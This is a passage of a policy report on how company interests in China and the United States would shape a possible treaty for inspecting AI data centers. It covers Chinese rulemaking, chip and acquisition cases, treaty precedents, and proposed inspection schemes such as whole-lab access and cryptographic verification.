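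| OpenAI | Seoul commitments; EU code; embedded evaluators | California's reporting law; EU rules | Tests by US and British institutes; agreements with four evaluators since November 2026 |

An older comparison comes from Italy, where the companies' responses are public. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in Italy, added privacy notices and age checks, and restored service within about a month. In January 2025, the same authority asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected. DeepSeek replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. The authority then ordered it to stop processing Italians' data too.

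A year later, DeepSeek was more accommodating. Italy's competition authority closed a separate investigation in January 2026 after the company agreed to warn users more clearly that its chatbot can give false information. Neither authority had asked for records as sensitive as job logs, but the change suggests that DeepSeek's earlier refusal was not a fixed policy.

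## Whether company preferences matter when the state decides

Most people would expect American companies to have some say in whether their country accepted AI inspections, but many doubt that Chinese companies would have any. Sheehan, in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, describes a common argument that Xi and the Communist Party have unchecked power to ignore their own rules. If they do, Alibaba's worries about its job logs would not affect a treaty, and American negotiators would only need to know what Xi wanted.

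It is hard to test whether company preferences affect the state's decisions, because companies and officials often want the same thing. When Beijing loosens a rule that companies dislike, it may be responding to them, or it may want faster growth anyway. Cases in which companies and officials disagreed are more informative.

### How the 2023 chatbot rules changed

On 11 April 2023, the Cyberspace Administration published draft rules for public generative AI services, such as chatbots, and invited comments until 10 May. It approved a final version internally on 23 May and issued it with six other agencies in July. The table draws on Sun and Zeng's comparison of the two versions in *China’s Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*.

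| Subject | April draft | July final version |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Companies must ensure that it is accurate and objective | Companies must take effective measures to improve its quality |
| Illegal output | Companies must keep the model from producing it again within three months | Companies must stop it, remove it and report it |
| Penalties for serious violations | Fines of up to 100,000 yuan; suspension or closure of the service | Suspension, with no fines under these rules |
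| Profiling users | Banned | No ban |
| AI that a company uses only internally | Unclear | Exempt |
| Inspection by Chinese regulators | Companies describe their data and algorithms | Fewer topics, but companies provide the data and algorithms themselves |

The final version also dropped a duty to check users' real identities, according to Cooley's *China Issues Measures on Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*.

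Sun and Zeng think that comments from companies, including Baidu, Xiaomi and SenseTime, and from lawyers and research institutes influenced the revisions. Duan, Cai and Jin, lawyers at Han Kun, also attribute the revisions to public feedback.

In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang (2024) argues instead that companies got gentler rules because the state wanted them too. The Chinese government invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products, so it has little desire to regulate them strictly. In 2023 it also had a weak economy to revive, and American export controls were already holding its AI companies back.

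Zhang's explanation fits the new articles that promote innovation, but a general wish for growth doesn't explain how officials knew which clauses were impossible to obey. No company can guarantee the accuracy of training data taken from the whole internet, and officials probably learned this from people who had tried to build a model.

The inspection clause is the most relevant to a treaty. Officials relaxed what companies had to achieve but, on Sun and Zeng's reading, gave themselves more access to the data, so any lobbying by companies against that access failed.

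### A gentler name and a missing law

Companies have also influenced Chinese AI rules before a draft appeared. Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China’s AI Regulations*, finds that mid-level officials, academics, journalists and company researchers shaped the first two major regulations more than Xi did. Companies persuaded regulators to use the term "deep synthesis" instead of the more sinister-sounding "deepfakes". The gain was modest, since the regulation still required them to label AI-generated content and register their algorithms with the government.

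Lobbying of this kind is much older than AI. In *The Business of Lobbying in China* (2005), the political scientist Scott Kennedy studied the steel, consumer electronics and software industries and found that companies often lobbied officials directly rather than through trade associations. Their influence varied considerably between industries.

The delay to a general AI law is weaker evidence of company influence. The State Council planned to prepare a draft in 2023 and again in 2024, but in its 2025 plan it promised only to "advance legislation for the sound development of AI", according to Geopolitechs. In its 2026 plan it promised faster work on comprehensive legislation, but none of the 14 bills it scheduled for the legislature was an AI law, according to The National Law Review's *China’s 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026). An official at the National Development and Reform Commission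 (NDRC), the state planning agency, promised faster work again on 3 November, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026).

MLex's *China's top legislature charts deliberate path on AI, new tech legislation* (2025) linked the legislature's caution to industry's calls for growth and American competition. Zhang Linghan, a Chinese law professor quoted by Geopolitechs, denied that the new wording made the law less urgent. She thought it reflected a broader plan to legislate on data, algorithms and particular uses as well. The delay suits companies that want few rules, but nobody has shown that they caused it.

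Companies have a more regular role in technical standards, which explain how to comply with a broader rule. In December 2024 the industry ministry announced a committee on AI standards that included people from large technology companies such as Baidu. If China joined an inspection treaty, a similar committee might decide what a job log must contain. A law requiring companies to record every job would be much weaker if the standard let them combine a thousand small jobs into one entry.

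### Ant, Nvidia's chips and Manus

In autumn 2020, Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, was preparing to sell shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong. It expected to raise about $34 billion, more than any company had raised in a stock market listing. On 24 October Jack Ma, who co-founded Alibaba and controlled Ant, criticised financial regulators in a speech in Shanghai. Regulators summoned him on 2 November. The Shanghai exchange halted the listing the next day, two days before trading was due to begin.

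Regulators had reason to worry about Ant before the speech, because it arranged many consumer loans while banks carried most of the risk. But the timing gave other executives good reason to keep their objections private. A wider crackdown followed and cost technology companies more than $1 trillion in market value, according to The Strategist's *Chinese innovation, regulation and AI*.

Zhang describes a cycle in which the government leaves technology companies alone, suddenly becomes strict and then relaxes again, according to The Decoder's *China's lax AI regulation is a strategic move to bolster domestic tech*. If she is right, a company's influence depends partly on the stage of the cycle. Beijing might listen to cloud companies' views on a treaty when it wants faster growth, but not during a crackdown.

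Purchases of Nvidia chips are a better test of influence, because companies' orders show what they wanted. In September 2025 the Cyberspace Administration told Alibaba and others to cancel their orders for Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000D chip. Several companies had planned to buy tens of thousands, according to Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025).

Beijing later relaxed its position on the H200, a more powerful chip. In January 2026 officials told Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance that they could prepare orders, according to Bloomberg's *China Tells Alibaba, Tech Firms to Ready Nvidia H200 Orders* (2026). The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) reported that by July the government was considering allowing fewer than 200,000 chips in total, and that each company had to state how many it wanted and why. Companies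 had requested more than twice that number, according to Zafar's *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban* (2026).

By August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s, according to Goel's *China allows limited Nvidia H200 shipments*. The US government would have let each buy up to 100,000, but Beijing wanted them to keep most of their chips outside mainland China to protect domestic chipmakers.

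The companies' chip shortage seems to have changed the policy. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) thought Beijing wanted to ease a bottleneck in training, but only temporarily. Officials still decided how much relief each company got. Chinese companies also had conflicting interests, since every Nvidia chip Alibaba bought was one Huawei might have sold it. An inspection treaty could divide them too, because they have different secrets to protect.

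In the third case, Meta bought Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese roots and a base in Singapore, for about $2 billion in December 2025. Meta promised that Manus would have no remaining Chinese owners and would stop operating in China, according to OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026). China's commerce ministry announced a review in January. On 27 April the NDRC ordered the companies to undo the deal, as Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta’s $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026) reported.

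Officials called Manus's two founders to Beijing in March and then barred them from leaving China, according to unnamed people cited in a Reuters report that Quartz (2026) repeated. The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026) reported that by June several early investors, including Tencent, were planning to buy the company back. In August Manus said it would soon be independent again and had to delete some users' data, according to CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal*.

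Manus is the closest of these cases to an AI inspection, because Beijing was deciding how much access foreigners could have to technology that Chinese engineers had developed. Beijing reversed the deal even though the buyer and the seller had both agreed to it. According to *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026), the NDRC's order was probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign takeover of an AI company under China's 2021 investment review rules. The companies therefore had no similar decision to guide them.

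Officials could block what Ant, Nvidia's customers and Manus wanted to do simply by forbidding it. Beijing could keep inspectors out of a data center just as easily. But if it admitted them, it would need the company's cooperation, because an inspection works only if the company finds its records and explains them. A company's wishes therefore matter more when the state accepts an inspection than when it refuses one.

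### The two-level game

In his 1988 article *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics*, the political scientist Robert Putnam described negotiation between countries as a two-level game, in which diplomats bargain with each other and with groups at home. Each country's "win-set" is all the agreements its domestic side would approve. The two governments can make a deal only if their win-sets overlap.

In a hypothetical negotiation, the United States and China must agree on how many days of job logs inspectors may read. The Senate would reject anything below 60 days as too short to catch a violation, and anything above 180 because American developers object. Beijing would accept up to 90, so the negotiators could agree on any number from 60 to 90. But if Chinese cloud companies convinced Beijing that more than 45 days would reveal too much about their customers, no number would satisfy both sides.

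A small win-set can also help a negotiator. If an American diplomat can truthfully say that the Senate won't accept fewer than 70 days, China may have to agree to at least 70 or get no treaty.

In the United States, a treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators who vote. If all 100 vote, companies that oppose an inspection treaty need to persuade only 34 of them to block it. The president can make some international agreements without a Senate vote, but a law requiring companies to admit inspectors would still have to pass Congress, where the companies could lobby against it.

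China's legislature also ratifies treaties, through its standing committee, but it would not reject one that the party leadership wanted. The government submitted the nuclear test ban treaty more than 20 years ago, and the legislature still hasn't approved it, almost certainly because the leadership prefers to wait.

Putnam's model can still apply to China, because he counted any domestic decision needed to approve or carry out an agreement as ratification, even an informal one. In China, those decisions would fall to the leaders of the party, the ministries, the security agencies and the armed forces, who would settle most of their disagreements before China signed anything. A company would need one of them to argue its case. The industry ministry might speak up for Huawei or the telecom operators, though senior leaders could overrule it.

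An American company can wait for the text of a treaty and then campaign against it in the Senate, but a Chinese company would have to object earlier and in private. American negotiators might see only that their Chinese counterpart refused to go beyond 45 days, and not learn whether the limit came from Alibaba or the army. If he said that companies had limited what he could concede, he would also be less convincing than an American who said the same of the Senate, because the Americans would know that Beijing can overrule its companies.

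Putnam also distinguished between a government that breaks an agreement deliberately and one that can't deliver what it promised. When the Senate rejects a treaty, other countries can see the vote and know which kind of failure it is. In China the failure might appear only after the treaty took effect, when ministries didn't write the necessary rules or companies didn't produce complete logs. American officials would probably suspect Beijing of cheating, even if it had tried and failed to get companies to comply.

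### Chemical companies and drug makers in Washington

The American chemical industry helped design the Chemical Weapons Convention long before the Senate voted on it. Its trade association advised US negotiators on how inspectors could check a plant without learning its secrets, and some companies hosted trial inspections. In 1989 industry representatives from many countries met government officials in Canberra and promised to support a ban.

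The companies also had a commercial reason to want the treaty, which restricts trade in some chemicals with countries that don't join. The association estimated that its members could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the United States stayed out. In April 1997 the Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26, seven more than it needed. The industry's support made it harder for opponents to argue that inspections would ruin American business, though the Senate still attached 28 conditions.

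The trade association for American drug makers, by contrast, opposed routine visits to its members' sites under the proposed biological weapons protocol, because an inspector might carry away a company's most valuable secret in a sample of a few cells. The drug makers also faced no comparable loss of exports if the United States rejected the protocol, which it did in July 2001. Their objections made that decision easier, but US officials also wanted to protect biodefence work and doubted that the inspections would catch cheats.

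AI developers resemble drug makers more than chemical companies, because a thief could carry a finished model out on a portable drive. Developers would also have no commercial reason to support a treaty unless staying out meant losing customers.

American AI companies disagree about domestic rules. In 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz backed Leading the Future, a political fund that started with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that wants stronger safeguards. None of this spending concerned foreign inspectors, so it is only a rough guide to how the companies would lobby on a treaty.

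Some American companies have used China's lack of a national AI law to argue against strict rules in the United States, according to Geopolitechs. If Chinese companies helped delay such a law, they also helped American companies that wanted less regulation.

In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued against the restriction in Washington and met Trump, and in July the administration said it would allow sales again. Officials connected the reversal with a deal on Chinese rare earths, so Huang's lobbying doesn't fully explain it. But he was free to argue in public against a national security policy, which Chinese executives have avoided doing since the Ant affair.

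Chinese founders sometimes meet their country's leaders. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reports that DeepSeek's Liang met Xi and the premier, Li Qiang, in the weeks after the company released R1 in January 2025. It is not publicly known whether he asked them for anything.

Academics have a clearer role than companies in China's international work on AI safety. The China AI Safety and Development Association represents the country in talks with foreign AI safety institutes and advises the government. Singer and colleagues report that the association brings together universities such as Tsinghua, state-backed research centers and groups under the industry ministry. Chinese negotiators could get technical advice from it without relying on the companies that inspectors would visit. However, academics may know less about record-keeping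 at commercial data centers.

### What companies control after the government agrees

Even after a government accepted inspection, its companies would still decide much of what inspectors learned. Inspectors could measure only some of this influence.

| What the company influences | What inspectors could observe | What they would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of its declaration | The difference between declared and counted chips | Sites that the company left out |
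| Speed of access | Hours between a request and the answer | Whether managers or officials caused a delay |
| Candour of its engineers | Whether separate interviews agree with each other and with the logs | What the engineers chose not to mention |
| Technical advice to its own negotiators | Changes between published drafts | Advice given in private |

The accuracy of declarations would be the easiest to compare between companies. If one company declared 40,000 chips and inspectors counted 41,200, its declaration would be 3 per cent too low, while another company's might be off by only 0.1 per cent. A single error could be clerical, but a company that undercounted every year would need to explain why.

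Speed is also easier to record than to interpret. If a private Chinese company took 30 hours to produce a log and an American one took six, the Chinese company might have been waiting for a ministry's approval. Inspectors could separate the company's delay from the ministry's by asking for the time of each step, including when the company requested approval and when the ministry answered. They would need many visits to conclude that state-owned companies were slower than private ones, or Chinese companies slower than American ones.

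Candour is the hardest to judge. Inspectors could ask two engineers separately why a training run had stopped and compare their answers with the log. If the answers matched, the engineers might be honest or well rehearsed. Pointing out a mistake that the inspectors hadn't found would be a better sign of candour, though an American engineer might do this more readily than a Chinese one whose government escort was in the room.

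Technical advice could have the largest effect, because it would shape the treaty that every company then followed. For example, a cloud company might tell its government that keeping detailed logs for more than 30 days would be too expensive, and a negotiator without technical help might believe it. But if each of 10,000 chips reported 100 measurements a second, at 8 bytes each, the cluster would produce roughly 250 terabytes a year. At $20 a terabyte, the disks would cost about $5,000, while the chips would cost $300 million at $30,000 each. Even with backups and staff, the company could easily afford to keep the logs for a year.

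## How the terms of inspection change what each side could accept

A company that would let inspectors count its chips might refuse to let them read its engineers' messages. Researchers have proposed both kinds of inspection and a system in which machines do most of the checking. No government has adopted any of these. Different companies would object to each proposal, depending on who the inspectors are, where they can go and what they can take away.

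### What the main proposals ask for

*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) describes the most intrusive proposal, whole-lab inspection, which needs almost no new technology. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the other country's leading AI companies, where they could question staff and examine machines. They could also read, but not change, the company's messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. Most AI companies already keep such records, so giving inspectors access might be as simple as creating accounts for them. AI agents could then search the records for suspicious projects.

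With this access, inspectors could check rules that a chip count can't, such as a ban on letting AI systems design their own successors. But they would also see nearly everything else the company was doing.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, July 2025), a report led from Oxford University, describes a way to keep those secrets from the inspectors. Devices on a data center's network would turn the data passing through it into short codes, called cryptographic commitments, and the other government would receive only the codes. Nobody can work out the data from its code, but changing the data would change the code.

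To prove later that a training run was legal, the company would encrypt the original data and send it to a neutral country, to a data center that both governments had inspected. Computers there would check the data against the codes, run the other government's tests on it, and report only whether the company had complied. If the company had edited its records to hide something, the codes wouldn't match.

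Inspectors would still have to visit the company's data center to make sure no cables bypassed the devices. Harack and colleagues think an inspector walking through a data center is very unlikely to notice anything highly sensitive. The larger problem is that the system doesn't exist yet, and they expect building it to take a few years of serious work. The neutral data center would have to withstand hacking by both governments. The system also couldn't fully check computations that use the internet, as many AI agents do.

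In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt work towards superintelligence, drafted a full treaty titled *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what DeepSeek's V3 took. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either could refuse. A council initially made up of only the United States and China would oversee the treaty, and each country would have a veto.

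Such a low limit would make it much riskier to close part of a site to inspectors. If a government reserved 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips for its armed forces, those chips could reach the limit in a little over two days at the training speed Scher and colleagues assume.

### Chinese conditions and American objections

In May 2026, around the time Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start AI talks, several Chinese scholars described the cooperation they would support. According to the newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University set three conditions: cooperation should be reciprocal, stick to high-risk issues and include developing countries. She wrote that China would not accept review or compliance rules "defined unilaterally by the US".

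Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University called a sweeping framework for US-China cooperation "unrealistic". She preferred narrow projects, such as technical exchanges on safety tests and joint exercises for AI emergencies. Her colleague Sun Chenghao wanted the two countries to agree on red lines for AI in the command of nuclear weapons.

These scholars were discussing AI safety in general, not inspection, and they don't speak for the government. But whole-lab inspection would be hard to reconcile with Cai's conditions. She warned against using AI security as a reason to treat civilian AI and cloud services as security matters, and inspectors would be visiting the businesses that provide them.

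The draft treaty would only partly meet her conditions. China's veto would stop Washington from writing the rules alone, but a two-country council resembles the closed club she opposes. Other Chinese experts might object less to such a council. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a foreign policy think tank, argued the same month that only China and the United States could lead the world towards effective rules.

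The main American objections are espionage and the loss of the US lead in AI. Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would give up the lead and might leak sensitive information. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Choussat and Khoja report that sceptics of a slowdown argue the United States would have to race because it couldn't be sure China had also slowed down.

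Choussat and Khoja answer the first objection by arguing that AI companies' secrets leak anyway. Researchers change jobs and publish their findings, and a determined government can hack a company or bribe its staff. This argument is stronger for training methods, which rivals often discover for themselves, than for a finished model. It also understates what an inspector could learn. A spy with one stolen password sees part of a company's network, while a whole-lab inspector would have the right to search all of it.

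American developers do not oppose verification in principle. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed a call by more than a thousand AI company employees for the US government to support international tools for pacing AI development. But supporting such tools is a much smaller concession than giving a Chinese official an account on the company's network.

### Who sends the inspectors

Suppose a treaty started with modest terms, under which an international team would visit declared data centers in both countries, count the chips, read the job logs on site and leave with only totals. China has accepted similar routine visits to civilian plants, and in the United States a warrant could let inspectors in if a company refused. Changing one term at a time shows which changes each side would object to.

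If American and Chinese officials replaced the international team, each government would trust the findings more. But the American officials would report to a government that sanctions Chinese companies, and the Chinese officials might pass what they learned to an American developer's competitors.

American and Russian inspectors visited each other's military bases for more than two decades, according to Choussat and Khoja. But they mostly counted weapons, and they were much more restricted at the sites where companies made them. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors monitored missile factories from outside, weighing and sometimes X-raying vehicles at the gate, Scher and colleagues write. One of these factories, in Magna, Utah, belonged to Hercules, a private company. A rival country's inspectors were therefore at an American company's gate for years, but they did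 not read its engineers' messages.

The draft treaty would also let inspectors block training runs. An American official could stop Alibaba from training a model, and a Chinese official could do the same to Google. Companies in both countries would probably object to that more strongly than to the visits.

### Whether both countries admit inspectors

Beijing would almost certainly refuse inspections that applied only to China. It has accepted one-way American checks on company audits and exported goods, but it got access to investors and parts in return, and those inspectors weren't examining its most advanced technology.

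Equal access would burden the two sides differently, because American developers keep more of their models secret and some Chinese developers may want to hide smuggled chips. Reciprocity would therefore satisfy Cai's condition, but it would not make either country's companies feel fairly treated.

The order of steps also affects what each side could accept. Choussat and Khoja suggest that the United States could slow its own AI development first and then offer China a mutual audit. This would suit Beijing, which says in nuclear talks that the strongest countries must cut first. American developers would have more reason to object, because they would give up some of their lead before anyone had inspected a Chinese company.

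### Which sites inspectors can visit

Under the draft treaty, any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be at a declared site. One modern server rack can exceed that computing power. A developer with a single large data center could declare it easily, but a state-owned operator that rents out machines in many cities would have much more to list.

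Inspectors would also have trouble checking that such a list was complete. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find data centers with as few as about 10,000 H100s, but might find it quite difficult to locate sites with fewer than 100.

A treaty could also let inspectors visit sites not on the list. The draft allows up to 20 of these challenge inspections a year in each country, with access within 24 hours. But the council has to approve them unanimously, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection on its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives no country such a veto. The veto would make the AI treaty easier for both governments to sign, but challenge inspections would be of little use against a secret data center that one of them wanted to protect.

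Military sites could have their own rules. The draft treaty suggests more automated monitoring and fewer foreign visitors at sensitive sites, though Scher and colleagues warn that other countries might find this unfair.

Harack and colleagues suggest putting military chips in a shipping container. Both governments would inspect the container before the army moved it to a secret location. From there, it would keep sending proof that the chips complied with the rules. The idea is speculative. The container's signals might reveal its location, and replacing a broken chip could mean taking the whole container back for inspection. If it worked, a state-owned operator could keep military customers' chips out of the halls that inspectors visited.

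### What leaves the building

Some checks would reveal almost nothing about a company's methods. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that physical access can often make up for technology that isn't ready. For example, inspectors could confirm, without reading any code, that each group of 128 chips had fast connections within the group but only slow ones to other chips. The chips could still answer users' questions, because text takes up little data, but the groups couldn't efficiently work together on a large training run, which involves exchanging far more. The method would therefore only suit data centers that don't train large models.

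Read literally, the draft treaty could legally put an American developer's model in Chinese hands, even though it seems to protect secrets by forbidding inspectors to take away data or storage devices. For monitored training runs, companies would have to show all their code and data to the treaty's technical body and give it copies of the model on request. That body would then have to pass everything it received to Washington and Beijing. The limit on training would at least keep the newest models fairly small.

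Whole-lab inspectors could leak information without copying anything, because they could remember what they read. Harack and colleagues suggest that if people have to examine sensitive records, they should be allowed to report only whether the company complied. These inspectors could also be barred from working for any government or leading AI company for some years. A company might still worry that an inspector would remember a valuable method after the ban ended.

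Chinese officials might also distrust the devices that the Oxford system relies on, since they questioned Nvidia in 2025 about alleged back doors in its chips. But as Harack and colleagues point out, the devices could be much simpler than AI chips, so the two countries could test them together or make them jointly in older factories.

### What each side gets in return

Under the draft treaty, member countries could normally sell each other AI chips, though sales of chipmaking machines would need the consent of both Washington and Beijing. Private Chinese developers would benefit most, because they could buy Nvidia's chips openly. Huawei would face more competition from Nvidia in China. The treaty would also restrict research into better AI chips, which could leave Huawei permanently behind.

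The draft gives countries 120 days to register their chips, with serial numbers where available. The United States could add an amnesty for companies whose smuggled chips are registered in that time, which would give Chinese developers less reason to hide them. American officials would dislike rewarding smugglers, but they would learn where the chips were.

American developers would get little in return except some assurance that their Chinese rivals had also stopped. That might be enough for a company that already wanted to slow down, but not for one that expected to win the race.

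### Which companies would object to which terms

The objections below are inferences. None of the precedents was a treaty inspection of an AI company, and several show what a government did rather than what a company wanted.

| Term | State-owned operators | Huawei | Private Chinese developers | US developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors come from the rival state | Washington could use the findings against them. New York's stock exchange removed all three in 2021. | The findings could lead to more sanctions. US restrictions reached its British subsidiary in 2019. | Inspectors could find smuggled chips or copied models. Zhipu's safety pledges didn't keep it off the Entity List. | Inspectors could steal methods. US drug makers opposed visits under the biological weapons protocol for this reason. |
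| Only their own country admits inspectors | Beijing would refuse for them. It rejects nuclear limits while others have larger arsenals. | It might agree in order to keep a market. It showed Britain its source code. | They might agree in return for investors or parts. Chinese companies' audit files opened to US inspectors in 2022. | Rivals would keep their secrets. West German nuclear companies feared this in the 1960s. |
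| Inspectors can visit undeclared sites | Some sites may have government or military tenants. Beijing refused laboratory audits in Wuhan. | It would want to agree on the place first, as it did in Banbury. | Inspectors could find undeclared chips. Chinese officials long delayed US export checks. | Another country's suspicion is weak grounds for a search. The 1998 chemical weapons law requires a criminal warrant. |
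| Copies of records leave the site | Records could reveal customers' secrets. China wanted audit papers to go through its own regulator. | Logs could show how well its chips work. Only security-cleared staff read its code in Banbury. | Records could reveal training methods. China restricted exports of TikTok's algorithm in 2020. | A copy could include a finished model. Congress banned sending chemical samples abroad. |
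| The US offers chip sales in return | They would probably welcome more chips, but Beijing might limit purchases, as it did in 2026. | Nvidia would take some of its customers. Beijing has limited Nvidia purchases to protect Chinese chipmakers. | They would probably welcome it. They asked for more than twice as many H200s as Beijing was considering. | Their rivals would get stronger. The chemical industry backed its treaty partly to protect its own exports. |
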